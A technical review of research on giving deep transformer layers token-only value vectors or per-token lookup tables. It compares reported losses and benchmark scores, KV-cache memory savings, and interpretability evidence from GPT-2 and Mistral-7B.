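In the first layer of a model with rotary position encoding, the stream contains only the token embedding, so the values there depend only on the token. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, add these values to those of every later layer n:

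v_j^n = λ_1 v_j^1 + λ_2 W_V^n x_j^n

The head then averages the mixed values with its usual attention weights. The numbers λ_1 and λ_2 can be fixed or learned. In models with 82 to 468 million parameters, this design needed 16.1% fewer parameters than a standard transformer to reach the same loss. The largest of these models reached the same loss with 20.3% less training data. A model with 1.6 billion parameters also did better than its standard counterpart throughout training on about 200 billion tokens.

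The embedding already reaches the deep layers through the skip connections, but Zhou and colleagues think that later additions dilute it. Adding first-layer values to later ones lowered the loss of an 82-million-parameter model from 2.739 to 2.712, while adding second-layer values had almost no effect. Adding first-layer queries or keys in the same way raised the loss slightly, to 2.742 or 2.746.

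A variant called SVFormer uses the first layer's values in every layer instead of contextual ones. This nearly halves the memory for stored keys and values, but the model requires 12.2% more parameters to reach the same loss as a standard model. On training sequences of 64,000 tokens, its loss was slightly lower than the standard model's (2.749 against 2.753), though Zhou and colleagues expect the standard model to overtake it with more training.

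Replacing the values only in deep layers worked better. In an eight-layer model, using first-layer values alone in the last three layers gave a loss of 2.696, well below the standard model's 2.739. Adding the contextual values back, with five times as much weight on the first-layer values, lowered the loss a little further, to 2.687.

In *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the values of half the heads in every layer after the first. The loss fell from 3.549 to 3.504 in a model with 60 million parameters, but only from 2.664 to 2.652 in one with 3 billion. In a model with 355 million parameters, replacing the values of more than half the heads began to hurt, as one would expect if some heads in these layers need context.

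### Values from the token alone

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, tested whether deep layers need the contextual part. They trained variants of a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, all with the same amount of computation (about 2 billion tokens for the standard model). They measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text. In some variants, each changed layer also learned a single number that scales its values.

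| Values | Layers changed | Scale | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | none | 0.854 |
| standard | last 4 | learned | 0.858 |
| first-layer values | all 12 | fixed | 0.872 |
| first-layer values | every second | learned | 0.851 |
| first-layer values | last 4 | fixed | 0.849 |
| first-layer values | last 4 | learned | 0.847 |
| own W_V applied to the embedding | every second | learned | 0.849 |
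| own W_V applied to the embedding | last 4 | fixed | 0.847 |
| own W_V applied to the embedding | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |
| standard plus first-layer values | last 4 | learned | 0.848 |
| standard plus own W_V applied to the embedding | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |

Removing context from the values improved the model when done only in the last four layers, but made it worse when done in every layer. The learned scale can't explain the improvement on its own, because it made the standard model slightly worse. Once the last four layers had token values, adding the contextual values back didn't improve the model further.

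In the mixtures, training also favoured the token part. Its scale exceeded 10 in the final layer, while training pushed the scale of the contextual part towards zero in several layers. The scales are hard to compare when the two parts come from different value matrices, since a larger W_V can compensate for a smaller scale. The comparison is fairer when the same W_V is applied to both the embedding and the stream.

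Giving each layer its own projection of the embedding worked slightly better than sharing one with the first layer (a loss of 0.845 versus 0.847). This suggests that it matters which properties of the token a layer takes, even when the token is the only source. But He and colleagues don't report how much the loss varies between runs, so the difference of 0.002 could be chance.

A value matrix that reads only embeddings can pick out that a word is plural and ignore its stem, so these heads don't necessarily copy tokens. The vocabulary table W_U W_OV W_E describes them better than it describes ordinary heads, because the table leaves out context and the values in these heads don't contain any.

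### From a value matrix to a lookup table

If a value depends only on the token, the model doesn't have to recompute it for every text. In a design called Bank of Values, He et al. therefore replace W_V in the last third of the layers with a table that has one learned value vector per vocabulary token. At each position, the layer looks up the token's row and multiplies it by the layer's learned scale. Each row starts as W_V applied to its token's embedding, and the rows can then change independently during training.

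They tested the design in a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters, again giving each variant the same amount of computation (about 8 billion tokens). The score is an average over 21 benchmarks, adjusted so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1.

| Values | Layers changed | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| first-layer values | all | 0.741 | 0.210 |
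| first-layer values | last 8 | 0.718 | 0.242 |
| own W_V applied to the embedding | last 8 | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| lookup table | last 8 | 0.714 | 0.272 |
| standard plus lookup table | every second | 0.712 | 0.268 |

The advantage of a separate projection for each layer is less clear here. The shared first-layer values have a marginally lower loss but a worse benchmark score. Adding the contextual values back slightly lowers the loss but also lowers the score. That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contextual values, because the combined version also changes a different set of layers and scales its values differently.

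The lookup table beats both kinds of projection, but it has far more parameters. Each table holds 32,768 × 1,536 numbers, so the eight tables add about 403 million, more than half the size of the standard model. He and colleagues describe the projection as equally expressive, and suggest that the table does better partly because it needs less computation per token, so the model is trained on more text. But a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix applied to the embeddings can't produce every table. For example, a table can store a feed-forward network's output for each token, which a linear map of the embedding generally can't reproduce. The extra capacity may therefore explain part of the gain.

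With 100 billion training tokens, the lookup table lowered the loss from 0.671 to 0.663 and raised the average benchmark score from 0.334 to 0.351, with improvements on 16 of the 21 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks are less reliable than the average. The table raised the score on CommonsenseQA by 0.086 in this run but lowered it by 0.010 in the shorter one. On analytical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, it lowered the score by 0.113 in this run but raised it by 0.026 in the shorter one.

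### When the table saves memory

With lookup tables, the last third of the layers don't have to store the values of earlier tokens during text generation. They only need the token numbers, because they can look the values up again. For a model with L layers and a text of T tokens, the saving is

(L/3) × d_model × (T − vocabulary size)

numbers. This is negative for short texts, since the tables take up the same space however long the text is. In the 780-million-parameter model, the two costs are equal at 32,768 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the tables save about 1.2 billion numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is a quarter of the memory for stored values. The saving can never exceed a third, because the other layers still store their values.

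A larger vocabulary raises the break-even point, to about 130,000 tokens for a vocabulary the size of Llama-3.1's. Processing several texts at once lowers it, because they can share the tables. The tables can also stay in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's, since the required rows are known before the deep layers run.

### Larger models and related designs

The largest model in He and colleagues' experiments has 780 million parameters, and they leave larger tests to future work. The closest later test is Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, which adds a token-specific vector from a table to the key and uses the sum as the value. In a model with 336 million parameters before the tables, this gave the following perplexities on Wikipedia text:

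| Values in all 24 layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| standard | 31.84 |
| table alone | 32.94 |
| standard plus table | 29.89 |
| key plus table | 29.82 |

The table alone did worse than standard values, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the early layers need context. The result can't show whether the deep layers need it too, because Kang changed all the layers together. The key-plus-table design also lowered perplexity in a larger model, from 21.52 to 20.79, but the tables increased the model's size from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Kang points out that these results don't separate the benefit of the design from that of the added parameters.

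Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) independently tested value residual learning in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with it on 23 billion tokens. Its average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 0.4846, against 0.4829 for the standard model. Three standard runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0021, so the gain is within the noise. This doesn't rule out a small improvement in loss, which is what most of the favourable results measure. Zhao and colleagues ran the method only once at this size and did not test it in their 3-billion-parameter model.

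The best evidence at 3 billion parameters comes from Wu and colleagues, whose design lowered loss by 0.012. They report a lower loss than standard attention at every model size they tested, although He and colleagues cite the design as one that performed worse. The design keeps contextual values in half the heads of every layer, so it doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter model can do without contextual values in its deep layers.

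### What deep heads in ordinary models read

Some deep heads in ordinary models could probably work with values that depend only on the token. The last four of GPT-2 small's 12 layers include the head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", one that copies the day, and the copy suppression head. Researchers reproduced much of each head's behaviour from the embedding and the output of the first feed-forward network. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head whose W_OV still produces some capital cities when given only a country's embedding.

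But the same four layers of GPT-2 small include an S-inhibition head, which reads from the second "John" a signal that the name has occurred before. A value computed from the token "John" alone can't contain this signal. Token values also couldn't replace the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that copy stored content, such as the letter of a correct answer, from a position whose token doesn't contain it.

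Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how much such context matters in Mistral-7B, without retraining it, by replacing the values of distant tokens in one long document and leaving their keys unchanged. Setting the values to zero raised the loss by 0.82, while replacing them with a code for the token's identity raised it by 0.44. Assigning these codes to the wrong tokens raised it by about 3, much more than setting the values to zero did.

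In a second test on 16 documents, Oskin replaced each distant value with the value the same token had at an earlier occurrence. This preserved 84% of the benefit of reading the distant tokens. Keeping only the part of the value specific to the current context preserved just 18%. The token itself therefore accounts for most of what the model takes from distant text, which supports the general idea behind Bank of Values.

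In Mistral-7B, however, the share of the contextual part rises to about a third in the last layers, where the retrained models don't use it. The head that relies on context most is in layer 20 of 32 and attends to earlier occurrences of the current word. The word itself would add little, because the current position already contains it, so it makes sense that the head takes other information from those occurrences.

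The two results are compatible because a model trained with token values can learn to divide the work differently among its layers. GPT-2 small already has S-inhibition heads in layer 7, where values would still include context under He and colleagues' design. A retrained model could do all of its S-inhibition in that layer and use its last four layers to copy names. Its earlier layers could also gather more context at the final position, leaving less for the deep layers to collect.

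A trained model can't adapt in this way when researchers change its input. Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers in GPT-2 xl early representations of the words outside the subject. These layers extracted the right answer at a rate of only 0.05 with raw embeddings and 0.59 with the output of the first layer. The keys changed too, as in their test with the subject, but the result shows how much the later layers depend on receiving input in the form they trained with. A low loss after retraining therefore shows that deep layers can learn to work without contextual values, but not whether a particular head in an existing model uses them.
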